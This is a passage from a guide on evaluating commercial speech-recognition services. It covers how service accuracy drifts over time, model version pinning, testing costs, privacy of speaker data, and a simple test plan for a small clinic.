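A service can change without the buyer noticing. *HAPI* (2022) compared the output of commercial speech, image and text services on fixed data between 2020 and 2022. Performance shifted in more than 60% of the 63 combinations of service and dataset. From 2020 to 2021, the average confidence score of Microsoft's speech service rose by 30% while its accuracy fell. A buyer who sent only low-confidence transcripts to human reviewers would have sent fewer while errors were increasing.

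A service can also improve substantially over time. *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (2023) tested archived versions of Apple's speech recognition on recordings of people who stutter. The WER fell from 29.5% with the autumn 2017 version to 19.9% with the spring 2022 version. Quoting the 2017 figure in 2022 would have overstated the error rate by about half.

A product's name isn't enough to identify what a tester measured, because the model can change while the name stays the same. In late 2026, Deepgram announced improved models for 13 languages and regional varieties, including Arabic, Bengali and Australian English, all still called Nova-3 (Deepgram, 2026). Customers can avoid such changes by naming a version in each request, according to Deepgram's guide to model versions. Otherwise the service uses the latest version, according to a Deepgram notice from 2023. Fixing the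 version keeps an evaluation valid for longer, but customers then miss improvements, which may be largest for the groups with the most errors.

The council could keep a small set of recordings from every group and run it monthly, which costs almost nothing once the reference transcripts exist. It could then repeat the full test whenever any group's error rate clearly changes.

### Cost, privacy and what a small buyer can skip

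The services' fees would be negligible compared with the cost of human work. With 40 speakers from each of the four groups and five minutes from each speaker, the council would have about 13 hours of audio. At the prices that Artificial Analysis listed for the leading services in November 2026, transcribing it would cost between about $1 and $18 per service. If a transcriber needs five hours for each hour of speech, two independent transcripts would take about 133 hours. Recruiting speakers and settling disagreements between the transcripts would take more time. So would getting a varied set of recordings. Appen and Hugging Face worked for four months to get the right range of accents, recording conditions and speaking styles into the leaderboard's private recordings.

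Testers can't measure accuracy gaps between groups without knowing speakers' personal details. Lin and colleagues cite a survey of 66 open speech collections in which more than a third did not record even the speakers' gender. But collecting these details creates a privacy risk, because a voice can identify a person and the details may include ethnicity or a medical condition. The council could store the details under code numbers, apart from the recordings, and publish results only for groups large enough that no one can pick out an individual. It should also get speakers' consent to send their voices to each vendor. Mei and colleagues opted out of data collection at all six services so that the vendors wouldn't train on the recordings, which also keeps vendors from training on a private test set.

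A small buyer, such as a clinic with three doctors, doesn't need to publish anything, write its own English normaliser or score how well transcripts preserve meaning. It can't afford to test enough speakers to measure a gap of a few points, so it shouldn't try to rank services whose error rates are that close.

The clinic needs its own recordings, including some from patients whose speech staff expect to be hardest to transcribe. Twenty consenting volunteers could each read or improvise a message containing five names, dates or doses. The resulting hundred values are roughly enough to distinguish a service that gets 91% of them right from one that gets 77% right. In an afternoon, staff can check the values and read the transcripts side by side, looking for missing stretches and invented sentences. If they note the model, settings and date, they can run the same recordings again when the vendor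 announces a new version.
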